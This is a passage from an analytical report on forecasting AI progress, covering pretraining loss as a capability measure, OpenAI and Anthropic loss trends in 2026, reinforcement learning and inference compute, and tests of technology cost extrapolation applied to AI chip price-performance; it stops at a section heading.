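If training compute is becoming less closely related to capability, pretraining loss might be a better predictor, since it already reflects the quality of a developer's data and algorithms. Outsiders could not check this for the leading models until 22 November 2026, when OpenAI published the losses of its base models. In the post *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that most AI techniques draw on an ability that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text, and proposed that developers use pretraining loss as a common measure.

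OpenAI reports the loss as log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that this is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, averaged over every token in the test text. A probability of one half therefore counts as 0.69 nats instead of one bit. GPT-4's loss of about 0.91 means it gave the right token a geometric mean probability of 40%, and GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 corresponds to 47%.

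OpenAI measured all its models on the same text, a sample of its own code kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the 13 models for METR and fitted two straight lines to their loss, meeting in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before that point and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excluded an unreleased OpenAI model whose loss is lower still. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on METR's work, puts the speed-up at about four to ten times, depending on how METR fitted the trend.

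Scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead. The formula also gives the growth in effective compute that would produce an observed fall in loss. This table assumes an exponent of 0.15 and a loss of 0.90 at the start of each one-year period.

| Assumed floor | Yearly growth in effective compute, loss falling 0.022 a year | Yearly growth, loss falling 0.156 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.3-fold | 7-fold |
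| 0.60 | 1.7-fold | 130-fold |

OpenAI has published neither the floor nor the exponent for its test, so the true figures could lie outside this range. Ordinary growth in compute and algorithms could account for the speed of 2026 if the floor is low, but a high floor would mean there was an extraordinary jump. In both rows, growth before 2026 is far below the roughly 15-fold a year implied by the industry's trends in compute and algorithms, so the slow growth of those years also needs an explanation.

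Anthropic responded on 4 December with its own curve. Kaplan (2026) presented it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, along with reservations about the measure. The table lists some of both companies' losses, as 机器之心 reports them, alongside Anthropic's in-house version of ECI. The companies used different test texts, so losses can be compared only within each company. Anthropic also tested Claude models at their best internal settings and OpenAI's models at public settings.

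| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's unreleased model of November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

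GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher, which is more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on the public index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Kaplan uses GPT-4.5 and o3 to argue against a limit based on loss alone, because it would stop GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Anthropic's loss fell more evenly than OpenAI's. It fell by 0.020 a year between Claude 1 in March 2023 (0.313) and Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 (0.250), then by 0.043 a year to the unreleased model in November (0.225). That is about twice as fast, compared with seven times for OpenAI. About half of the fall since April appears only in the unreleased model. According to Techkoll, METR also finds Anthropic's acceleration less clear than OpenAI's, and notes that part of the contrast arises because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026.

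The companies' declines in loss since April look more alike as a percentage of each company's starting loss, at about 17% a year for both. Before April, the rates were about 2% for OpenAI and 6% for Anthropic. This comparison is crude because the lowest possible loss presumably differs between the two test texts, but it suggests that much of OpenAI's larger acceleration comes from its slower decline before April.

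Forecasts from extending the trend also depend on the date of the break. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. Its unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732. If loss falls by 0.156 a year, OpenAI would reach that range in about two and a half to four months. At the old rate, it would take 18 to 28 months.

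There is little evidence for the abilities that OpenAI associates with this range. Its models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

### Why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster

One explanation is that AI systems now speed up the research that lowers loss. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, interprets METR's November assessment of Anthropic as evidence that AI labour has roughly doubled the speed of progress, but also thinks that part of the recent gain came because progress had become easier, for instance through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's post supports the AI explanation only weakly, because it says an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which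 would place the largest effect of AI research after the break in the data.

gw, a pseudonymous commenter, offers a more ordinary cause in *gw's Shortform* (2026). OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, which appeared around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. Five or six months then passed before the model that gw identifies with GPT-6.2. Outside estimates put the longest training runs at three to four months, so OpenAI had time to apply its backlog of ideas and to use computing power that had built up in the meantime. gw treats this as the default explanation that others must beat, without claiming to know that it is true.

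OpenAI's burst in 2026 probably came partly from a backlog, since it looks more like recovery than a lead. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to its unreleased model in November 2026, OpenAI's loss fell 20%, while Anthropic's fell 28% over the same months. But a backlog at OpenAI would not explain why Anthropic's loss also began to fall modestly faster, so a common cause such as AI-assisted research may have contributed. Data from 2027 should help to separate the two explanations, because the fall in loss would slow as a backlog ran out, whereas help from AI should grow as the models improve.

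The break could also come from how OpenAI measured the loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) raises the possibility that the record makes no correction for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o. For example, if the total loss on a passage is 91 and the old tokenizer cuts it into 100 tokens, the average loss is 0.91 per token. If the new one cuts it into 95 longer tokens, a model that predicts the passage equally well has an average of 0.96. Such a change could have hidden real progress in 2024 and made the early line too flat. It could not have caused the fall after February 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again, to one with shorter tokens.

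OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of test text is also small, and Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this. In a small sample, chance could easily distort a difference of 0.02 between two models, but it is less likely to explain a fall from 0.90 to 0.76 when every model was tested on the same text.

Ord has also objected that the loss might exaggerate general progress, because the text is code and recent models train on more code than older ones. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026), Ivanov measured the losses of 19 models with downloadable weights on code, web pages and miscellaneous text. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and the study's main result was nearly the same whichever set Ivanov used. This weakens the objection, though OpenAI may have changed its training mix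 more than the developers of those models did.

Loss may become a worse guide to capability once companies use it to set limits. Customers pay for finished products, so a developer could let its measured loss rise at almost no commercial cost. Kaplan's examples include changing how training winds down, adding a second training objective, and leaving the test text in a format the model has rarely seen. In Ivanov's extreme case, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite loss because it gives some correct tokens zero probability, but it could still be very capable. Figures from before November 2026 are safer to extrapolate from because developers had less reason to distort them.

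### Reinforcement learning and reasoning at use time

OpenAI's ECI capability scores began to rise faster in 2024, while its loss was nearly flat. In 2026 the loss began to fall faster, but the scores have shown no matching change. Reinforcement learning explains the 2024 difference. It teaches a base model to use what it has learned, for example by writing out intermediate steps and checking them. OpenAI measures the loss before this stage begins, so reinforcement learning can improve answers without changing the published loss.

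Total training compute also hides growth in reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute for pretraining and increases the compute for reinforcement learning from 1 unit to 100. Reinforcement learning compute has grown a hundredfold, but a forecaster who tracks the total sees it only roughly double, from 101 units to 200.

These gains may end when reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, because the two stages must then share any further growth in compute. The blog post *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* (about 2025) made this argument when Grok 4 was already close to that point. It estimated that if the extra growth stopped soon, the lasting effect would be to bring the long-run trend forward by less than a year.

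In late 2026 the blogger nostalgebraist compared companies' scores in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Anthropic's scores did not speed up in 2024 but began to rise about twice as fast in late 2025, much as OpenAI's had a year earlier. Nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's speed-up came from the same shift to large-scale reinforcement learning, which it made later than OpenAI. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's speed-up. The data are sparse and do not rule out that AI assistance also helped Anthropic.

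Ivanov estimates how much capability grows outside pretraining by fitting the index scores of 19 reasoning models to their base models' loss and their release dates. At a fixed loss, scores rose 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models gained 13.3 points a year in total, so about half of their progress (52%, with an interval from 35% to 75%) did not need a lower loss. The sample covers only 18 months, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

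Reasoning also moves compute from training to use. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues distinguish sequential reasoning, in which a model writes a long chain of steps before it answers, from parallel reasoning, in which it produces many attempts and picks one. If a single attempt succeeds 20% of the time and the model can recognise a correct answer, ten attempts raise its success rate to 1 − 0.8^10 = 89%. They use ten times as much compute as one attempt, while training compute and loss stay the same. Parallel reasoning works best where answers are easy to check, as in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, a benchmark that gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools.

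Game-playing programs showed the same effect years earlier. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero combined a trained network with a search through possible moves. In 2017 DeepMind rated the network alone at 3,055 on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players, and the network with search at 5,185. An estimate based on training alone would have greatly understated the program's strength.

Reasoning uses very little compute per answer, but the total across many users can be large. A model like DeepSeek's V3, which uses 37 billion parameters per token, needs about 1.5 × 10^15 operations to write 20,000 tokens of reasoning. About 2.2 billion such answers take as much compute as the model's pretraining run. A forecast of AI capability that counts only training compute omits reasoning compute, which can exceed training compute within months of a popular model's release.

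On 5 December, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered an explanation for the second half of the puzzle. They suggest that models differ both in loss and in how effectively they use additional output tokens, Techkoll reports. Models can write as much as they need on both ECI and METR's own capability index, so using tokens better raises their scores even if loss barely changes. If this is right, OpenAI's models improved mostly through better use of tokens before 2026 and more through lower loss since, while the combined result rose more steadily. METR describes notes like this one as unfinished and less thoroughly reviewed than its reports.

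If a model gets each step of a 100-step task right 99% of the time, it finishes the task without error 37% of the time. If it learns to catch and fix half its mistakes, that rises to 61%, and its loss, which measures how well it predicts one token at a time, could stay the same.

If this hypothesis is right, a benchmark that forbids models to write anything before answering should show a break in 2026 like the one in loss. In partial support, 机器之心 reports OpenAI's finding that, as loss falls, its models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning.

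Developers can keep increasing inference compute only while customers will pay for it. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that recent gains mostly did not rely on unsustainable increases in inference costs. A comment on the post proposes comparing how fast the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles with how fast the models' time horizons double. If cost doubles faster, each extra hour of task length is becoming more expensive, and the trend in time horizons depends on customers' budgets as well as on the models. Human labour is a natural comparison, because the cost of paying a person to do a task rises roughly in proportion to its length.

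## Testing extrapolation on the cost records of many technologies

The records of AI chips cover about two decades and a single industry, so they offer few chances to check whether extending a trend works. Many other technologies have also become cheaper over time, and researchers have used dozens of their cost records to make thousands of test forecasts.

### The Performance Curve Database

Most of these tests use the Performance Curve Database, which Béla Nagy and collaborators assembled at the Santa Fe Institute. A typical record gives the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit of a technology in each year, such as a transistor or a watt of solar capacity. Many records also give the number of units produced.

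Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) searched research articles, government reports and market research to gather the data for *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. They kept every record that covered both cost and output, used the same unit throughout, and ran for at least ten years without a gap. This gave them 62 technologies with records of 10 to 39 years.

The mix of technologies is uneven because the team used whatever data it could find. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) uses a closely related set, in which 39 of the 53 improving technologies are chemicals, plastics and metals. Many of those 39 records come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. Only four of the 53 count as hardware: the transistor, the DRAM memory chip, the hard disk and the laser diode. A forecaster who applies the results to AI chips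 is relying mostly on evidence about products such as polystyrene and aluminium.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, warn that the data probably have a strong sample bias, because they come from published studies of falling costs. Researchers have less reason to publish a cost curve for a product that never became cheaper. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, instead used patents to estimate improvement rates for nearly every definable technology. Patents cover many more technologies, but they measure progress only indirectly.

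The records also contain measurement errors. A 1970 television was better than a 1950 one, so the change in price understates the progress. Some records list prices instead of costs, which makes a change in profit margins look like a change in the technology. Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* (2023) republishes Farmer and Lafond's data, which run from 1929 to 2013 and end before the boom in AI chips.

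### Six rules for forecasting cost

Nagy's team compared six rules that economists and engineers had proposed. One is a generalised form of Moore's law, in which a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, proposed in 1936 that cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. The other four rules are variations on these two.

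| Rule | What determines the cost |
|---|---|
| Moore's law | Time |
| Wright's law | All units ever made |
| Lagged Wright's law | All units made up to a year earlier |
| Goddard's law | Units made in the current year |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | All units ever made, and units made in the current year |
| Nordhaus | All units ever made, and time |

People often attribute Wright's law to learning by doing, in which workers and engineers find improvements as they gain experience. Goddard instead attributed falling costs to economies of scale, because a large factory can make each unit more cheaply than a small one.

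The researchers tested the rules by hindcasting from every possible starting year in each record. They scored each forecast by the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs, so forecasting twice the true cost counted as the same size of error as forecasting half of it.

Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law was less accurate over short periods, and the rule that uses both total and current output was less accurate over long ones, probably because its extra parameter let it fit chance variation in the early data. The Nordhaus rule fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that the team dropped it from the final comparison. For the other rules, the square root of the error grew by about 0.025 with each additional year ahead.

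Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules. The costs of beer and refined sugar were easy to forecast with any of the rules. A forecaster therefore gains more from knowing how erratic a technology's record is than from choosing the best rule.

### Why Wright's and Moore's laws are hard to tell apart

The near-tie has a simple explanation, which the economist Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. Suppose that cost changes at a continuous rate μ a year (negative if it falls) and the total number of units ever made, x, grows at a rate r:

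cost = a·e^(μt) and x = c·e^(rt)

Solving the second equation for t and putting the result into the first gives:

cost = a·(x/c)^(μ/r)

This is Wright's law with an exponent of μ/r. If output grows steadily, any technology that follows Moore's law will also follow Wright's.

The data fit this identity closely. For transistors, Lafond and colleagues measured μ = −0.498 and r = 0.582, which implies an exponent of −0.856. Fitting Wright's law directly gave −0.849, meaning that cost fell 44% with each doubling of the total number of transistors ever made. For solar panels, the identity and the direct fit both give −0.38, meaning that cost fell 23% per doubling.

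Cumulative output grows smoothly even when yearly output does not, because one good or bad year changes the total only slightly. For the plastic PVC, the growth rate of yearly production had a standard deviation of 13.6 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for cumulative production. When cumulative output grows this smoothly, knowing it adds little to knowing the date.

Some of the fitted exponents make little sense as learning rates. The exponent for US milk, −2.59, implies an 83% improvement with each doubling of cumulative production. But cumulative production grew by only 0.7% a year, so a doubling would take about a century. The exponent is so large because the milk record starts late in the product's history and the researchers had to estimate all earlier production.

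Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison on 51 technologies with a different statistical method, and Wright's law again did only slightly better. Its advantage appeared mainly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts. The test also favoured Wright's law because its forecasts used the true future output. In practice, a forecaster would have to predict output first, and errors in that prediction would add to the error in the cost forecast.

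A trend line can also fit well where Wright-style rules do not. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (2016) compared 28 areas of technology and found a close fit between the logarithm of performance and time in all of them. Curves that used patent counts to measure effort fitted well in fewer than half. The study concluded that Moore's law better describes long-run progress across many designs, and that experience curves may suit a single design made in one factory. Its evidence is about fit to past data, which is weaker than a hindcast.

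Researchers need a case in which output did not grow steadily to separate the effects of time and experience. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses American military production in the Second World War, which rose and fell with military needs. Ford's output of its M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the spring of 1944, yet labour hours per car kept falling. Across more than 500 products, experience and time each explained about half of the fall in cost, though the effect of experience varied greatly between products.

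The choice between the two laws matters for AI chips because their output has grown unevenly. Suppose price-performance improved 40% a year while the world's installed computing capacity grew 3.3-fold a year. Suppose capacity then grows only 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent sales. Under Moore's law, price-performance keeps improving 40% a year, or 29-fold in ten years. Under Wright's law, improvement slows in proportion to the logarithm of the growth in output, to 29% a year, or 13-fold in ten years. If experience explains only about half of progress, as it did in wartime, the rate falls between these two. The calculation is rough because it measures output in computing capacity, which also rises when each chip gets faster.

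### A random walk in place of a fitted line

The 2013 study calculated typical errors for each rule, but a forecaster also needs to know how likely different outcomes are. Farmer and Lafond worked out these probabilities for Moore's law by changing how they treated departures from the trend.

The usual method fits a straight line to the logarithm of cost. Suppose a product's cost has fallen 10% a year, and then a shortage leaves it 30% above the line. A forecaster who trusts the line expects the cost to return to it, so the forecast for next year is a sudden drop. Farmer and Lafond start from the latest cost instead and apply the average yearly change to that. They treat cost as a random walk with drift:

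y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of cost, μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n is a random shock. K, the technology's volatility, is the standard deviation of the shocks. Shocks in this model are permanent. If a shortage raises the cost by 30%, all later costs are 30% higher than they would otherwise have been.

A forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the last m yearly changes. Since those changes add up to the difference between the last value and the first, the estimate depends only on the two ends of the record:

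estimated μ = (y(last) − y(first)) / m

The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest value plus τ times this drift. It can go wrong for two reasons. New shocks arrive every year, and after τ years their combined variance is K²τ. The estimated drift is also uncertain, with a variance of K²/m, and the forecast multiplies any error in it by τ, which adds a variance of K²τ²/m. Adding the two gives:

expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

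The table shows the expected squared error in multiples of K².

| Years ahead (τ) | New shocks | Uncertain drift, m = 5 | Total, m = 5 | Total, m = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 16.3 |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 45 |

In short-range forecasts, most of the error comes from new shocks, which more past data cannot remove. When the forecast reaches further ahead than the record goes back, uncertainty about the drift causes more of the error than the shocks do. A 20-year forecast based on five yearly changes has an expected squared error more than twice as large as one based on 16.

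The forecaster must also estimate K from the same short record. This multiplies the expected squared error, relative to the estimated K, by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 for m = 5 and 1.15 for m = 16.

Farmer and Lafond can pool very different technologies because the formula depends only on K, τ and m. Dividing each error by the technology's own volatility puts the errors for milk and memory chips on the same scale. If the model is right, all the rescaled errors should follow the same Student t distribution, which resembles a bell curve with somewhat thicker tails.

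### Thousands of test forecasts

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each of the other 53, they used five consecutive yearly cost changes to forecast the cost in every later year, up to 20 years ahead, then moved forward a year and repeated the process. This gave 6,391 forecasts.

The errors grew with the horizon in the way the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts. The researchers attributed the gap to shocks that last more than one year. In their revised model, the change in cost in any year includes a new shock v and a fraction θ of the previous year's shock:

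y(t) − y(t−1) = μ + v(t) + θ·v(t−1)

If θ is 0.63, a shock that raises cost by 10% this year adds about another 6% next year. The way the data were collected can produce this pattern. For example, if a record lists the average price for each year and the price drops in July, part of the drop appears in that year's average and the rest in the next year's.

Correlated shocks increase the forecast error because they reinforce one another. For long horizons and long records, they multiply the expected squared error by about (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²), which is 1.9 when θ is 0.63. With θ = 0.63, the model matched the size of the errors at nearly all horizons up to 20 years, and the distribution of the rescaled errors passed a statistical test. The model failed badly when it assumed no correlation.

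Longer records improved the forecasts. When the researchers raised m from 4 to 16, the errors fell about as much as they should if each technology's drift and volatility had stayed constant. Technologies sometimes change pace, but old data still help to estimate the average rate of change.

### Faster progress is less predictable

Across the 53 technologies, those that improved faster also had larger shocks. Farmer and Lafond fitted this line:

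K = 0.02 − 0.76μ

The line explains 87% of the variation in volatility.

| Technology | Drift per year | Volatility |
|---|---|---|
| US milk | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Solar panels | −0.10 | 0.15 |
| DRAM | −0.45 | 0.38 |
| Transistor | −0.50 | 0.24 |
| Hard disk | −0.58 | 0.32 |
| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | 0.83 |

A drift of −0.50 means that cost falls 39% a year, since e^(−0.50) = 0.61. Farmer and Lafond know of no prior reason to expect costs that fall faster to fluctuate more. They suggest that investors who want faster progress may have to accept more risk, or that fast improvement may amplify fluctuations. Either way, forecasts for computer hardware are among those that need the widest error bars.

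### A ten-year forecast for transistors

The full formula for the variance of the forecast, with correlated shocks, is:

variance = K² × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

For transistors, the drift is −0.50 and the volatility is 0.24. This example uses a ten-year horizon, 16 yearly changes of past data and θ = 0.63. The median forecast is that cost will fall by a factor of e^(0.50 × 10) = e^5, or about 148.

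For the spread, τ + τ²/m is 10 + 100/16 = 16.25. The fraction that multiplies K² is 29.1, and K² is 0.0576, so the variance is 1.68 and the standard deviation is 1.29. Since y is a natural logarithm, one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of e^1.29, or about 3.6. There is therefore roughly a two-in-three chance of a fall between 41-fold and 540-fold. The two-standard-deviation range is from 11-fold to about 2,000-fold.

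The width of the forecast range depends on the inputs. If shocks were uncorrelated, one standard deviation would be a factor of 2.6. The transistor record has 37 yearly changes, and using all of them lowers the factor from 3.6 to 3.2. More data cannot reduce it much further, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from future shocks.

Farmer and Lafond made a similar forecast for solar panels, starting from the 2013 price of $0.82 per watt. Solar's drift of −0.10 gives a median price of about $0.15 in 2030. But its volatility is larger than its drift, so they estimated about a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013, even though prices had been falling for decades.

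### The same method for AI chips

The database has no record of AI chips, so a forecaster must supply every input. The cost trends in the section on price-performance support a gain of about 40% a year, or a drift of −0.336 in the log cost of an operation. The fitted line across technologies gives a volatility of 0.02 + 0.76 × 0.336, or 0.28. MIT's price data run from 2007 to 2025, so m is 18. The calculation also assumes that θ is 0.63 for chips, as it was for the pooled technologies, that the forecast starts in 2025, and that AI chips will behave like a typical technology in the database.

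The median forecast for 2035 is a 29-fold gain in operations per dollar, and one standard deviation is a factor of 4.3 in either direction. The next table shows how changing a single assumption affects the forecast. In the second row, the faster trend also raises the volatility, because the fitted line relates volatility to trend.

| Assumptions | Median gain by 2035 | Range of one standard deviation |
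|---|---|---|
| 40% a year, volatility 0.28, 18 yearly changes | 29-fold | 7 to 124 |
| 49% a year, Epoch AI's current estimate, volatility 0.32 | 54-fold | 10 to 300 |
| 40% a year, volatility 0.23 | 29-fold | 9 to 98 |
| 40% a year, only five yearly changes | 29-fold | 4 to 206 |

The volatility of 0.23 in the third row comes from a second curve that Farmer and Lafond fitted to the same technologies on logarithmic scales. The last row is for a forecaster who thinks only data since about 2020 are relevant, perhaps because buyers and chip designs have changed so much.

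One standard deviation in the first row equals a little over four years of progress at the average rate, so a price level expected in 2035 could easily arrive in 2031 or 2039.

The assumed volatility is the hardest input to check. In Epoch AI's purchase data, the logarithms of the yearly gains for 2024 and 2025 have a standard deviation of 0.31, close to the assumed 0.28, but two years are very little evidence.

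The method also includes the gains from past inventions in the drift. Excluding the one-off gain from matrix units, price-performance grew only about 20% a year by the earlier rough calculation. At that rate it would grow sixfold in ten years, which is just below the first row's one-standard-deviation range. A forecaster who expects no comparable invention should lower the median, because widening the range around 29-fold would leave its centre too high.

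### Weak points of the test

Farmer and Lafond chose their 53 technologies with hindsight, by testing whether each one's cost had fallen over its full record. Among the 13 they left out, the cost of nuclear electricity rose about 14% a year, and crude oil and petrol showed no downward trend. Their results describe how well extrapolation works for technologies that turned out to improve, but a forecaster who picks a promising technology early can't know that it will. AI chips have clearly improved so far, but nobody can yet tell whether they will still belong in the improving group in 2040.

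The researchers also repeated the analysis on random halves of the 53 technologies, and the growth of the errors looked the same. The test shows that no small group of technologies accounts for the result, but it can't detect a bias that all 53 share.

Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 because it made the model's errors match the observed errors, so the good match is partly a result of that choice. When they estimated θ separately for each technology, the average was only 0.25, and a model with that value failed their test of the error distribution. In the transistor example, using 0.25 would reduce one standard deviation from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 3.2. Fitting a single parameter to thousands of forecasts leaves limited room for overfitting, but the gap between 0.63 and 0.25 suggests that something other than correlated shocks also adds to the errors. Farmer and Lafond accept that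 a single θ for all technologies is probably wrong.

The 6,391 forecasts are also far from independent, because forecasts from neighbouring years use overlapping data. Long records also produce many more forecasts than short ones. The 79-year milk record yields about 1,270 forecasts, or one in five, and it measures performance instead of cost. Farmer and Lafond found that giving each technology equal weight made no important difference.

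The most important weakness for AI timelines is that progress tended to be slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years. At shorter horizons, optimistic and pessimistic errors roughly balanced. The evidence for the long-range bias is thin because fewer technologies have long enough records. But the test excluded technologies that failed to improve, so the true tendency to over-forecast is probably stronger. The ten-year forecast for AI chips is just within the range where the test found no bias, but a forecast for 2045 is beyond it. A cautious forecaster would therefore lower the median for 2045 as well as widen the range.

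### Exponential or faster than exponential

A random walk with constant drift implies that progress is exponential on average. Some researchers have argued that progress in computing is faster than exponential.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, examined six long data series on storing, sending and processing information. Five of the six reach back to the nineteenth century, and the series on calculation speed runs from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes and transistors to modern chips. The researchers kept only the points that set a new record. They could reject a plain exponential in all six series because doubling times had shortened over the decades.

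They then tried three curves that allow faster progress. The first joins two exponentials at a break. The second is a double exponential, in which the growth rate grows exponentially. The third is hyperbolic, so the doubling time falls by a fixed amount each year.

Suppose that performance doubles every two years at first and the doubling time shrinks by 0.03 years annually. After ten years, performance has grown 43-fold, compared with 32-fold for a steady two-year doubling. After 50 years, it has doubled 46 times instead of 25, which makes it more than two million times higher than under the steady trend. After 67 years, the doubling time reaches zero and performance becomes infinite. This is physically impossible, so any hyperbolic trend has to break down before its doubling time reaches zero.

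All three curves fitted the past about equally well but diverged widely when extended. The researchers call such fits an unreliable guide to the future. They are especially wary of the curve with a break, since a trend that has changed once can change again. One possible reason for the acceleration is that output began to grow faster, which under Wright's law would make costs fall faster.

*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives two forecasts for 2030. It uses a chart by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil of calculations per second per $1,000 since 1900, adds a gaming card from 2023, and draws a double exponential through the points by eye. On this curve, price-performance was doubling every 0.93 years in 2023 and would improve about 1,000-fold by 2030. An ordinary exponential gave an improvement of about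 tenfold.

The author argues that each kind of computing hardware follows an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then levelling off. A forecaster who studies only GPUs measures the later part of one such curve and misses whatever replaces them. The author also says that simple exponential forecasts made a decade ahead would have been consistently too low over the past hundred years.

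Most of the gap between the two forecasts comes from a disagreement about the rate in 2023. If price-performance had kept doubling every 0.93 years without accelerating, it would have grown about 180-fold in seven years, which is nearly two-thirds of the way from 10-fold to 1,000-fold on a logarithmic scale. Evidence on how fast hardware was improving around 2023 is therefore more relevant to the dispute than the choice of curve for the twentieth century.

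That evidence favours the slower rate. One commenter, a former chip designer, pointed out that price-performance improved 100-fold in the six years to 2003, but the next 100-fold gain took nine years and the one after that eleven. The implied doubling time lengthened from 0.9 years to 1.4 and then 1.7. These figures also contradict the post's claim about past forecasts. Someone in 2003 who extended the previous six years' growth would have expected a 1,000-fold gain by 2012, ten times the actual gain.

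The latest point on the chart is also uncertain. The post lists NVIDIA's RTX 4090 gaming card at 83 TFLOPS, but another commenter noted that this figure covers only its general-purpose circuits, and that the card's matrix units reach 661 TFLOPS in an 8-bit format. Using the 661 TFLOPS figure would raise the card's price-performance eightfold, but it would also change the unit of measurement, because the older calculations on the chart used more than eight bits of precision.

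Other commenters raised physical limits. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^(−21) joules at room temperature. One commenter argued that a reliable chip would need at least a hundred times kT per erasure, or about 4 × 10^(−19) joules. An FP16 multiply-add takes 1.5 × 10^(−12) joules in Dally's figures for NVIDIA's chips, which is 3.6 million times as much. Even if each multiply-add involves several thousand erasures, efficiency could still improve several-hundredfold. Landauer's principle therefore doesn't rule out rapid progress before 2030, although the size of atoms may limit transistors sooner.

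The post's author replied that prices can fall even if chips don't get faster. Commenters cited reports that NVIDIA's profit margin was 80% to 90% of the selling price. If competition eliminated that margin, chips would become five to ten times cheaper, but this could happen only once. The drop would account for at most one of the two factors of ten that separate the forecasts.

Data since 2023 allow a first test of these forecasts. Between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold in Epoch AI's data on the AI chips companies bought. The exponential forecast of a tenfold gain by 2030, or about 39% a year, implies about the same rise, while doubling every 0.93 years would have given about eightfold. The close match is partly luck, since nearly all of the rise came after mid-2024. The test also compares purchases of datacentre chips with a curve drawn through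 the best performance per dollar in each period, and high demand for AI chips kept their prices up.

Farmer and Lafond's formula, applied to the same seven years with the assumptions used above and data from 2007 to 2023, gives a median gain of 10.5-fold by 2030, with a one-standard-deviation range of 3- to 34-fold. A 100-fold gain would be about two standard deviations above the median, and a 1,000-fold gain nearly four. Because the formula assumes a constant drift, it isn't independent evidence against acceleration, but it shows how unusual a 1,000-fold gain would be for a technology. Price-performance rose 2.5-fold by the end of 2025, so reaching 1,000-fold by the end of 2030 would require it to double every seven months for five years. In 2025, the fastest year in Epoch AI's purchase data, doubling took almost thirteen months.

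## Testing extrapolation on measures of AI capability

Researchers have much less data for testing forecasts of AI capability than forecasts of cost. Epoch AI's longest ECI series begins in March 2022, and METR's time horizons begin with GPT-2 in 2019. Few models have set a new record on either measure, so each hindcast yields only a handful of overlapping forecasts.

### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

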